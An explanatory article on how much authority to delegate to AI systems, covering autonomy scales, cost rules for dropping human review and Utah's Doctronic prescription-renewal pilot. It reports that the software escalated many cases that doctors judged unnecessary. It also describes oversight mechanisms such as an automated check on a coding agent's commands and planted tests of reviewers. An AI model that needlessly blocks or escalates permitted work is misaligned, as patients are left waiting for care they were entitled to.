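# Deciding how much control to give AI systems, field by field

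## What is delegated, and what is traded for speed

Delegation to an AI system means giving it authority to take a kind of action without a person approving each instance. Hospitals, road regulators, courts, welfare agencies and grid operators all have to decide whether to delegate, who grants the authority, on what evidence, within what limits, and how to take it back. Simple machines such as thermostats have long acted without a person's approval, and engineers have had a vocabulary for the subject since the 1970s. More recently, AI systems have begun to do in seconds tasks that used to require a professional's judgement, so the person who approves each step is often the slowest part of the process.

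The US state of Utah has opened prescription renewals to AI in a pilot under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. When a patient who has taken the same blood-pressure tablet for three years is about to run out, somebody has to check the dose, look for newer drugs that interact with it, ask about side effects and send an order to the pharmacy. An AI system can enter this job in four ways. First, it can advise the doctor to renew, and the doctor decides and writes the order. Second, it can prepare the order and wait for the doctor's signature. This is prior review, in which a person examines each AI decision before it takes effect and can change or reject it. Third, under later review, it can send the order at once, and a doctor reads all such orders, or a sample of them, at the end of the week. Fourth, it can send the order without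 anyone checking it unless something goes wrong.

The tablet and the software may be the same in all four cases. Authority passes to the software when a weekly reading replaces the signature, because people have then agreed only to a general practice and no longer to each patient's renewal.

Such permission almost always comes with conditions. Operating limits set the tasks, places, people and conditions within which the system may act on its own. For example, a system that renews prescriptions might be limited to adults and a list of forty common drugs, with no change of dose. Escalation hands a case to a person, either because a rule requires it (the patient reports dizziness) or because the patient asks. There also has to be a fallback, meaning the person, system or safe state that takes over when the AI stops or someone switches it off. In a clinic, the fallback is a doctor with time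 to do renewals, but a clinic that has relied on the AI for a year may no longer have one.

### Ability, permission and scope

How well a system renews prescriptions is separate from how much it may do alone. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without its user's involvement. Agents are programs that pursue a task over several steps with tools such as a browser or a database. By this definition, a program that can only do sums but runs all day in the background with nobody watching has much more autonomy than a powerful agent that must consult its user before every action.

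*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), written from inside ExxonMobil, makes the same distinction. It compares agents with employees, who may be entirely able to do a job and still need approval first. In its scheme, an assessment of a system's ability limits how much permission the system can be given, but doesn't determine how much it should get within that limit. The company can then lower the permission after a bad month, or raise it after a good one, without reassessing what the system can do.

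AI systems are often allowed to do less than they can. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, studied how people use its programming agent and found that the models could handle more autonomy than they exercised, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. New users turned on automatic approval for every action in about 20% of sessions. Anthropic sells agents, so it has some interest in treating this gap as a shortfall, but the gap could as easily reflect sensible caution.

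Scope is a separate matter. A system that may renew prescriptions for one class of tablet has authority over a task, while one that may practise medicine has authority over a field and would decide for itself which tasks a patient's case calls for. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and measures for agents, reproduces a scale by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel that runs from a single automated task to a range of tasks, then to all tasks in certain circumstances, and finally to all tasks with no oversight. The evidence for one step does not carry over to the next. Ten thousand correct renewals are evidence about the next renewal, but almost none about whether the same system would recognise heart failure as the cause of a patient's tiredness.

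### Scales for dividing the work

The oldest scale still in common use comes from underwater engineering. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, and set out ten ways to divide a job between a person and a computer. At level one, the person does everything up to the final command. Higher up, the computer lists the options, then recommends one. At level five it acts if the person approves, at level six it announces the action in time for the person to stop it, and at level seven it acts and then reports. At level eight it reports only on request, at level nine it reports only when it selects something to report, and at level ten it also determines whether to do the job at all.

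The doctor's signature belongs at level five and the weekly reading roughly at level seven. At level six, which the four versions of the renewal left out, the order waits in a queue for an hour and goes out unless the doctor stops it.

A single level of automation can't fully describe a job that contains several kinds of work. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the decision out. Designers can automate each to a different level. A clinic might let software retrieve a patient's records and check for drug interactions on its own, leave the choice of treatment to the doctor, and then have the software transmit the order automatically. The paper's primary criterion for judging such a design is its effect on the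 performance of the people involved. The machine's reliability and the consequences of its decisions are secondary. Two effects that experimenters have since measured help explain this order of priority. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. Deskilling is the loss of human ability at a task after a machine has taken over part of it. Either can make doctors worse at their remaining share of the work than they were before the software arrived.

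Feng and colleagues describe the five levels by the role the user plays. As operator, the doctor does the renewal and calls on the agent for help. As collaborator, the doctor splits the work with the agent and can take over any part. As consultant, the doctor answers the agent's questions while it runs the job. As approver, the doctor hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. As observer, the doctor can only read the log and press an emergency off-switch.

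An approver signs off only on the consequential steps, so someone, or the agent itself, has to decide which steps those are. Feng and colleagues leave open how an agent could do this reliably, and how to keep people from approving steps without properly reviewing them. Zheng and colleagues also define five levels, and expect most real applications to stay at the lowest three, where a person still does the work, makes the decision, or supervises reversible actions.

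Where an arrangement sits on any of these scales depends on what reviewers actually do as well as on the written policy. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if approvals are a formality, the agent's real autonomy is higher than its stated level. Its test for genuine review covers how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal, and whether they notice a wrong one that testers have added to the queue, with the action itself safely blocked.

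### A rule for dropping prior review

The case for delegation is usually a case about time and money, and its core fits in one line. Drop prior review when

(error rate without review − error rate with review) × average loss per error < cost of review + cost of delay.

As an invented example, suppose the AI makes a mistake in 0.5% of renewals when nobody checks first and in 0.3% when a doctor does, and that review and delay together cost $12 per renewal. Dropping review then adds two mistakes per thousand renewals. If a mistake costs $5,000 on average, the added mistakes cost $10 per renewal, so delegation saves $2. If a mistake costs $10,000, they cost $20, so delegation loses $8. Delegation breaks even when the average mistake costs $6,000.

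A small change in the unreviewed error rate can alter that answer. If the rate is 0.6% instead of 0.5%, the break-even loss drops to $4,000, so delegation is not worthwhile at $5,000 either. Estimating a rate near 0.5% to within a tenth of a percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes roughly 19,000 renewals checked for correctness.

The harm from delay is also hard to pin down, because it falls on more people than the patient whose case is under review. Each minute a doctor spends on one draft delays every draft behind it by a minute. *Queue & AI* (2026) includes this delay in a model where a draft is worth reviewing only if its risk of error passes a threshold. The threshold is higher when congestion does more harm and lower when a missed error would do more harm. Under this model, the case for checking a given prescription is weaker on a busy day than on a quiet one, even though nothing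 about the patient has changed.

The rule also has to use the error rate that review achieves in practice, which may be far from what its designers hoped for. In August 2026 Anthropic made an automated check the default for its programming agent on individual and team plans, replacing requests for users to approve each action. Users had been approving 97% of those requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, people stopped a planted dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. These are the seller's own figures, and the testers had less to lose in a test environment than on their own code. If the figures are taken at face value, the subtraction in the rule comes out negative, because human approval took time and let more dangerous commands through. However,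 the agent returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

People can review some of a machine's decisions without reviewing all of them. Chow's rule, an old result in statistics, sends a case to a person when the machine's confidence is too low. Under the rule in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a person reviews a case when the chance that the machine is wrong, times the cost of that particular error, exceeds the cost of review plus the expected cost of the reviewer's own mistakes.

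One example is a program that predicts from weather and flow data whether the Columbia River is warm enough on a given day to harm salmon. The example weights a missed warm day 100 times as heavily as a review, and a false alarm three times as heavily. If the reviewer is perfect, a prediction of "safe" is then worth reviewing once its chance of being wrong passes 1%, and a prediction of "too warm" once it passes 33%. Errors in prescription renewals are also unequal, because wrongly refusing one sends the patient to the doctor, while wrongly granting one may send the patient to hospital.

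On the river data, the mixed policy using Chow's rule had the lowest cost. Counting one review as one unit, sending every day to a person would cost 1.0 a day even if the reviewers never erred. A fully automatic policy that took the unequal costs into account cost 0.596, while Chow's rule, which sent 31% of days to a person, cost 0.416. The more elaborate risk estimator that Yu and colleagues built was slightly better at spotting likely errors but cost 0.567.

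Two further results in the paper apply to almost any field. The first is that reviewing a group of cases raises accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often on those cases than the machine, which on the river data meant more than about 93% of the time. A less accurate reviewer makes the decisions worse. The second result concerns cases that look unlike the training data. Yu and colleagues decided in advance that the program should treat its chance of error on these cases as at least one half, which under their costs sends them to a person. At ten other river stations, this rule flagged every case, leaving the program with no delegated authority. It was the lowest-cost policy at eight of them, but only on the assumption that review was perfect and unlimited.

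### Where the rule breaks

The rule uses an average loss, which is a poor guide when a very small share of errors are enormous. If a mistake costs $5,000, the imaginary clinic has a margin of $2 a case. A $50 million disaster once in every 25 million renewals would wipe out that margin, and no pilot could measure a rate that low. Even if the estimate were correct, people might refuse the trade. A company that the disaster would bankrupt has good reason not to treat it as equivalent to millions of small savings with the same total, and a public that would have to live through it has even better reason.

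A thousand doctors make different mistakes, but one system running in a thousand clinics can make the same mistake in all of them on the same morning. Either pattern can produce an error rate of 0.5%. Suppose a software update makes the system miss a drug interaction that is present in one renewal in a thousand, and doctors review one order in fifty afterwards. On average, the first bad order appears in their sample after 50,000 renewals, by which time about fifty patients have received one. Later review does find flaws like this, and a single correction then fixes the problem in every clinic at once, which isn't possible when a thousand doctors make different mistakes.

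The sum also combines gains and losses that fall on different people. The clinic keeps most of the $12, while the patient gets a quicker renewal but also suffers any injury. A positive total means that the winners could compensate the losers and still be ahead. Whether they do depends on liability law, insurance or a compensation fund. Without any of these, a clinic that looks only at its own accounts would drop review however large the loss to patients. Zheng and colleagues say that an agent should never have more autonomy than the organisation behind it is prepared to be accountable for.

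Last, review after an action can replace review before it only if someone can still undo the action. Zheng and colleagues contrast an agent that commits changes to a code repository, where the earlier version survives, with one that sends control commands to an industrial chemical process. A prescription renewal falls somewhere in between. The pharmacy can cancel the order until the patient collects the tablets, and the doctor can still stop the course later, but nobody can take back doses already swallowed. Holding the order for a few hours before it becomes final might provide much of the safety of a doctor's signature with a fraction of the effort.

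These objections suggest handling different cases within one service differently. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses common terms for three human roles: a person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop monitors and steps in on exceptions, and a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews the totals. It recommends combining these roles according to the stakes, with individual approval for cases that exceed a set value or involve vulnerable people, because approving everything becomes rubber-stamping as volume grows, and a person who sees only totals learns of individual harm late.

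### What a clean record can prove

The rule requires an error rate, but a careful pilot study may record no errors. Surgeons met this problem in the 1990s, when some reported series of keyhole operations with no deaths, or even no complications. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them that such results prove little. They used the "rule of three", which they took from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. Under this rule, if n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

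If each trial fails with probability p, the chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still give a perfect record at least one time in twenty is the solution to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. The approximation holds for more than about 30 trials.

Three hundred renewals without an error therefore rule out an error rate above 1%. That doesn't help the imaginary clinic, whose decision depends on whether the rate is 0.5% or 0.3%. A system that errs once in 200 renewals would complete 300 without a mistake about 22% of the time. A thousand renewals without an error would rule out a rate above 0.3%. Showing that the $50 million disaster happens less than once in 25 million renewals would take 75 million renewals without one.

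All this assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble future cases, and that someone would notice the failures. A thousand prescription renewals for patients on the same two drugs are mostly repeated tests of one drug combination. A trial on healthy forty-year-olds is weak evidence about frail eighty-year-olds, and a bad renewal may harm the patient months after the count of failures has ended.

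Using the upper bound in the cost rule as if it were the best estimate is also a mistake. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper limits chosen for caution can backfire in later decision calculations, and that supposedly neutral statistical assumptions conflict with one another. At the clinic, after 1,000 clean renewals and at $10,000 a mistake, the upper bound of 0.3% implies a loss of $30 a case, far above the $12 that review and delay cost. Two standard "neutral" starting assumptions give average error rates of about 0.1% and 0.05%, or $10 and $5 a case, so under either one the same clean record would justify dropping review instead of keeping it. The paper recommends being "candid" rather than conservative, which means stating what one already knew about such systems before the trial and carrying the whole range of uncertainty into the decision.

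No practical trial can settle in advance how much control to give an AI system, so one answer is staged delegation, which widens the system's authority in steps, each conditional on evidence from the step before. Where the law would forbid even the first step, a regulatory sandbox can allow it by temporarily exempting a company from some rules so that it can test a new service under supervision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) endorses the staged approach for AI agents. It recommends that developers relax approval requirements as performance data accumulate, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default", and that the people who deploy an agent match their oversight to the risk and reversibility of each action.

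Giving an AI system control in steps slows the handover only if the standard for passing each step is written down before the results come in. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a theoretical paper on software that reads financial documents, requires this. Developers choose the confidence level for automatic acceptance using one set of documents, test it on a second, untouched set, and may not relax it after seeing the errors. If no level satisfies every constraint, the system does not qualify to act alone under that policy.

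## Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah signed a contract to hand over prescription renewals in stages to software from Doctronic, a company whose chatbot has answered people's health questions since 2023. The contract set how many renewals doctors would check before the software could send orders by itself, but not how often the doctors had to agree with the software.

The permission came through a regulatory sandbox. Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and gave it the power to suspend a state rule for one company and one product. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the head of the agency that regulates the field, usually the Division of Professional Licensing, must also sign. A suspension's first term lasts at most 12 months, and only the legislature or the agency's rulemaking can change the rule permanently.

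The office's *Regulatory Relief Process* lists eight steps that applicants now go through. As part of this process, outside reviewers with clinical and technical experience read a proposal of 20 to 50 pages or more, and officials try to break a working copy of the product. Doctronic and the state signed their agreement in October 2025. Renewals began in December (The Salt Lake Tribune, 2026), and the state announced the pilot on 6 January 2026.

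### One request through the system

The contract Doctronic signed with Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, still headed *Draft Agreement*, includes the company's description of each step. Suppose a patient has run out of lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug. She opens a free account, proves her identity through an outside verification service, and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose from the picture and matches the name on the label to her identity. If it can't do this, the request ends and she gets an email address for technical support.

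Next the software checks Surescripts, a network with records of prescriptions that pharmacies have filled. If it finds a more recent prescription with a different dose or schedule, it sends the case to a clinician licensed in Utah.

If the records match, the software asks what condition the tablet treats, whether it is working, and whether the patient has noticed side effects or new symptoms. It also asks about allergies, recent illness and every other medicine or supplement she takes, and whether she has had the blood tests the drug requires. It then applies clinical guidelines to the answers and either approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case to a doctor. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist can see that the order came from an AI system and can also refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors. The patient pays $4, according to Azra Bihorac's article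 *Who renews your prescription?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026).

The software operates under fairly tight limits. It may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, and the list of about 190 permitted drugs leaves out injections and short courses of antibiotics. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician in person or by video.

### What the state waives, keeps and can end

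For the length of the agreement, the Division of Professional Licensing promised not to treat the software's renewals as unlicensed practice. It also waived some telehealth rules, including the duty to keep a medical record and make it available to each patient. The division will not take action against a doctor for relying on the software if the doctor's only part in a renewal is to be the named prescriber.

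That clause is hard to reconcile with what the office now tells the public. Its answers to common questions state that the licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched" and that having a named physician makes a practitioner accountable for every order. Under the Doctronic agreement, that practitioner faces little risk of action by the licensing authority over a renewal that only the software considered.

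All other state and federal law stays in force, including privacy law, and injured patients keep their right to sue. But Doctronic's terms of service made that right less useful. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the terms said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied that any doctor–patient relationship existed, and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May the office proposed removing the first two provisions for renewals and lifting the cap. At the end of August, a *JAMA Internal Medicine* article by Jaiswal and colleagues, as summarised by Nonalgorithmic, still described terms that denied the relationship, capped damages and required individual arbitration. The office now says its agreements forbid companies to disclaim liability broadly and require them to insure against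 malpractice by the AI or cover the risk themselves.

The office or the company can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, after which the ordinary rules apply again. The state doesn't have to prove that anyone was harmed. Ending the agreement would also be easy in practice, because after only a few thousand requests Utah's clinics should still have the staff to do renewals themselves.

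### Three stages and no pass mark

Under the agreement as signed, a Utah doctor reviews every AI renewal for the first 250 patients before the order goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, the software sends its orders directly and doctors review every decision afterwards. After that, they review 5–10% of renewals each month, and escalated cases are analyzed quarterly.

The office has since tightened the first of these steps. Each of the nine groups of medicines now advances separately, once patients have filled 250 prescriptions in that group, and the office still has to approve the move. Deseret News (2026) reported that the pilot had not reached 250 in every group by late April.

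The signed agreement requires a review of every case in the second stage, but two Fierce Healthcare articles, *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* and *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, describe a check on 10% of cases. The office's list of later changes contains only the new 250 rule and the removal of two drugs, neither of which reduces the second-stage review to a sample. The 10% figure matches the upper end of the sample in stage three, so somebody may have confused the two stages.

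The pilot was still in stage one seven months after its launch, when Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that doctors remained in the loop. Most of the pilot probably stayed in that stage through September, because the software had completed fewer than 600 renewals by the end of the month and at most two of the nine groups could have reached 250. The agreement's first term ended in October 2026, and continuing it required a decision by the office. In mid-November, Nonalgorithmic still described the service as open to patients.

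By the rule of three, a stage could rule out an error rate above 1.2% after 250 renewals without an error, and above 0.24% after 1,250. Counting each drug group separately is an improvement, since nearly all of the original 250 patients might have been taking blood-pressure tablets. But the groups are broad. "Inflammation/Pain" includes ibuprofen, asthma inhalers, prednisone and the lupus drug hydroxychloroquine. A drug that makes up 2% of its group would appear about five times in 250 renewals, and five renewals without an error would rule out only an error rate above 45%.

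Pavelle says many patients come back almost at once for a second or third prescription, so the 250 prescriptions come from fewer than 250 people and are not independent trials. The software may also change between stages. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where it has been too cautious. After such a change, the earlier cases are evidence about a version no longer in use. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law who also advises Utah on healthcare AI, warned of this kind of "scope creep", according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. She argued that once customers have accepted a system, its maker may be able to change it with less scrutiny than at the start.

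The agreement requires Doctronic to measure, in stage one, the share of requests the AI approves, how often doctors agree with it, and the share of orders that reach the pharmacy without a technical fault. Stage two adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor, and stage three adds patient satisfaction and speed. The agreement sets no numerical target for any of these measures, and the office's list of amendments doesn't add one. The state told the medical board in April that it could cancel the pilot if Doctronic missed its "safety benchmarks", but without numerical targets it is hard to say what would count as missing one.

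Utah's later agreements do have pass marks. Legion Health, which renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs, has to meet two, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Nolla Health, which treats acne, must also show that its software missed no "hard stops", the rules that force it to block a case or hand it to a person.

| Pilot | Prior review | Agreement needed to move on | Next stage |
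|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | One doctor, 250 prescriptions in each drug group | No figure | Doctors review every decision afterwards for 1,000 patients |
| Legion | One doctor, 250 requests | Above 98% | Doctors review 1,000 requests afterwards, with agreement above 99% |
| Nolla | Two doctors, hundreds of cases | At least 95%, with no missed hard stops | Doctors review cases weekly afterwards |

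A pass mark on a small sample is still a loose standard. Legion could pass with four disagreements in its first 250 requests, a result compatible with a long-run disagreement rate of up to about 3.6%. But both sides accepted the standard before they saw the results.

### What the reviewing doctors found

In May 2026 the state published figures for Doctronic's first five months. The sample was small, and the company's own doctors did the reviews. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The first doctor to review each case agreed with 91% of the recommendations to renew. A second doctor reviewed the cases where the first had wanted more information, and at least one of the two found renewal appropriate in 97% of all recommended cases. Doctors judged 69% of the escalations to be right and 31% too cautious.

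Out of every 100 cases, the software recommended 72 renewals. The first doctor agreed with about 66 of these, only the second agreed with four, and neither agreed with two. The software escalated the other 28 cases, of which about 19 needed a doctor and nine did not. *Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, said the results looked "very reasonable". The state accepted the unnecessary escalations, calling overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

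Neither of Doctronic's agreement rates would have met Legion's 98% mark, although the two companies handle different drugs and the state may count agreement differently for each. Second opinions could only raise the 97% rate, because the second doctor saw only cases that the first had questioned. If second doctors had also read the renewals that the first ones approved, they would probably have questioned some of those.

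The same problem affects the state's claim, in its *Healthcare AI* slides for the medical board, that reviewers agree with the AI as often as with each other. Testing this properly requires two doctors to independently read a random sample of cases, including the easy ones. In its guidance, the office now asks companies to publish their disagreement rate beside a measured rate of disagreement between human reviewers.

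According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident about three months into the pilot, and the company rated the disputed cases no higher than "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside team that attacked the system found possible weaknesses, but the office thought they were unlikely to hurt ordinary users. These findings are reassuring about the pilot as it then ran, but they are weaker evidence about the safety of the software alone, because in stage one a doctor could stop a bad order before the patient took the drug.

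A fuller set of numbers came out in October, when the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained Doctronic's reports to the state and the public radio station KUER published them. According to the summary in Nonalgorithmic, patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600, about a quarter. Two reviewing doctors both disagreed with the AI on 13 renewals that they flagged for safety concerns.

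The low completion rate is hard to reconcile with the 72% from the spring. The earlier figure may have left out requests that stopped at the identity check or the photograph, or many patients may have given up before the end. Either way, most people who tried the service did not get a renewal from the AI, which limits how much time it can have saved them.

But the 13 flags fit the earlier data fairly well. If doctors reviewed only the completed renewals, the flags make up at least a little over 2% of them, close to the 3% that neither reviewer had approved in the spring. Doctronic's public claim of 97% agreement and the journalists' 13 safety flags may therefore describe much the same cases.

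Verification of the company's figures remains a weak point. The office says that it verifies the key numbers and that the law requires it to audit each pilot while the agreement is in force. But by the autumn, when the first term was nearly over, an independent review had only just begun, and the state was relying on 10 volunteer clinicians to carry it out.

### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board advises the state on regulating doctors. Its chair told the Associated Press that members learned of the pilot from news reports in January (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). Doctronic's proposal had described the pilot as a chance for the board to learn and had promised to share the results with it.

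On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked in a letter for the pilot's immediate suspension. They argued that each refill is an occasion to adjust the dose, look for side effects and new interactions, and check that the drug still works, and that patients who keep renewing without that reassessment could stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years. They also objected that nobody had consulted them.

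The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the two officials who had signed the agreement said that the pilot already met the standard of care because a doctor was reviewing every renewal. They added that several medical professionals had examined the pilot before launch and prompted many changes. They also suggested that board members had sidestepped the state's open-meetings law by writing outside a public meeting. In KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026), the department said that the board's concerns seemed "rooted in misperceptions" and that the law had not required consultation.

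The state's main argument defends only the first stage. The board was worried about renewals that no doctor reviews in advance, and those begin in stage two, so the argument won't address the board's concern if the pilot succeeds and moves to that stage. In July, Perrone reported that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon, and that none of the five AI specialists who oversaw the pilot was a doctor.

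The board's position is also incomplete, because it compares the software with a doctor who reassesses the patient at every refill. Many refills are approved without that reassessment, and a covering doctor may clear a long queue of requests with only a glance at each. Testing whether the software does worse than such a doctor would mean giving both the same requests and following the patients, which the agreement does not require.

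Relations have since improved. The state and the board set up a joint working group on AI, and the office now presents new proposals to the group before approval. The American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board in a June letter to press for strong safeguards and preserve physician oversight.

### Health records and laboratory results

The most concrete dispute is over which patient information the software can access. A pharmacy record shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not that her kidneys are failing, that her blood pressure has dropped too low on the current dose, or that a hospital stopped one of her drugs last week. All of this may be in the electronic health record at her usual clinic. The software asks whether she has had the appropriate blood tests, but she may not know the results or what they mean for her prescription.

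Jaiswal and colleagues noted in August that Doctronic's public documents do not show that the system can read laboratory results or doctors' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they wrote. When Doctronic's own reviewers declined to endorse a recommendation, they too wanted more information, such as a laboratory result to confirm that renewal was safe. The agreement rates don't show how much the missing information matters, because the doctors judged each case on what the software had gathered. If an important result was missing and nothing in the case suggested it, the doctor and the software could agree and both be wrong.

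The office considered three responses in its memorandum of 6 May 2026. Option A would have barred an AI renewal unless the software could retrieve the patient's records or the patient accepted a free video appointment, after which Doctronic would keep its own record. Under option B, Doctronic would recommend record retrieval or the video appointment at the patient's first or second visit, and would note the reason if the patient declined both. Option C would have left the pilot unchanged. The office recommended option B.

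The office argued for option B partly on grounds of access. By one estimate in the memorandum, 22.1% of Utah adults have no regular primary-care provider, and a strict requirement could shut out many of the people the service is meant to help. The office also argued that option A would hold the AI to a stricter standard than existing services meet. Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval, and telehealth companies routinely renew drugs for patients whose earlier records they have never seen.

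The memorandum contains a good response to the comparison with pharmacists and emergency doctors. A pharmacist may remember the customer, and an emergency doctor can examine the patient, but a text conversation with software allows neither. The office also conceded that missing information does the most harm in long-term illness, which is the only kind the pilot covers.

The office's reassurance about the drug list is less convincing. It reasoned that mandatory records would add little safety because the list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But later in the same memorandum, it proposed that patients on the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, or on the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel, should have current laboratory values on file before a release. It also proposed a blood test within 30 days of the first refill for the diuretic chlorthalidone. All four drugs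 were on the list. So were levothyroxine, for the thyroid, and sacubitril-valsartan, for heart failure, which Nonalgorithmic also names as needing blood tests for safe use.

Under those proposals, the software's authority would depend on the drug. For the three anti-clotting drugs, the software would ask about bleeding, recent declines in neurological function, new painkillers and planned surgery, and would refer the patient to a doctor if any answer was yes. The first supply would last 30 days, a doctor would see the patient at about day 90, and further reviews would follow twice a year. The software could not renew short, tapering courses of steroids, and a patient on long-term prednisone would see a doctor at day 60 and every quarter after that.

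The state has acted on some of this by removing flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, and butalbital, a headache drug, from the drug list. Its slides for the medical board also mention improved requirements for health records, but the office's later list of contract changes includes no records requirement.

### Evidence of benefit

Utah planned at the pilot's launch to track costs, the effect on clinics, and whether patients got their drugs sooner and took them more reliably. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said it had no robust evidence of benefit, because most of those measurements were planned for later stages. It had heard encouraging anecdotes about service at any hour and in several languages, and some pharmacists found the system convenient when a patient's prescription needed reauthorising. The five-month figures added no information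 about patients' health.

The pilot's design is part of the reason. As long as a doctor reads every recommendation, the pilot can't show how much of doctors' time the software would free, and a patient may still wait for the doctor. The main benefits can appear only after the state relaxes the review, so the state has to make that decision on evidence of safety alone.

Advocates instead cite a national estimate, used by both the state's memorandum and Doctronic, that failure to take prescribed medicine is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Pavelle attributes roughly 30% of the problem to friction in getting a prescription. That 30% includes people who can't afford the drug as well as those who have run out of refills, and only the second group needs what Doctronic offers. Heavy repeat use, which Pavelle calls "off the charts", shows that some patients like the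 service, but many might otherwise have phoned their doctor rather than gone without their tablets.

### The other Utah pilots

Utah has since applied the same approach to riskier tasks. Legion's pilot, the closest to Doctronic's, covers maintenance drugs for conditions such as depression and anxiety. It excludes antipsychotics and benzodiazepines, and the software hands the case to a human at once if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. Another company, August AI, has a renewal pilot too. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on to the state's experiment by October 2026.

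Nolla's software assesses a patient's acne and recommends a first prescription rather than a renewal. KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) describes this as the first state-regulated route for an AI system to issue an initial prescription, with doctors still reviewing every case. The software can choose only creams and other treatments for the skin, and it must turn away or escalate minors, pregnant patients and severe cases. Another company, Expect Fitness, offers assessments and physical-therapy exercises. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the new pilots the state presented in October included physical therapy after childbirth and a role for outside evaluators.

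The rules for the acne and physical-therapy pilots also make it easier to withdraw the AI's authority quickly. If a patient suffers a severe adverse event or the system fails badly, the company must tell the state within 24 hours, and doctors immediately go back to reviewing every decision. Doctronic's October 2025 agreement requires the company to report harm and lets the state cancel the pilot, but it does not automatically restore prior review.

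## Competing plans for licensing clinical AI

Utah's pilots rely on temporary exemptions. A permanent rule has to specify who may authorise an AI system to treat patients, what proof is required, how long the authorisation lasts, and who pays if the system harms a patient. The United States has no comprehensive federal framework, so states are writing their own. Tanner reported in *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (2026) that state legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026, and that 22 states had enacted a total of 33 laws by the end of July. The standard of proof remains unsettled. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, said "we don't know" whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy would be good enough for software that detects sepsis.

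### Device approval

The oldest approach is to treat the software as a medical device. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system it allowed to give a screening result without a doctor also reading the image. The software examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes, which can lead to blindness. A clinic with no eye specialist can take the photographs and get a result within minutes.

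The evidence came from a trial of 900 patients at ten primary-care sites, with targets fixed beforehand. The software had to detect more than 85% of patients whose disease was worse than mild and correctly clear more than 82.5% of the rest. It detected about 87% and cleared about 90%. The permission was as narrow as the trial, covering only adults aged 22 and over who had diabetes but no earlier diagnosis of retinal disease. A usable photograph could lead only to a referral to an eye specialist or a repeat test in a year, neither of which commits a patient to treatment.

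This kind of device authorisation has no end date, although the FDA can withdraw it. It also does not settle who compensates an injured patient, which mostly depends on state law. The maker of IDx-DR chose to carry malpractice insurance for the software's results.

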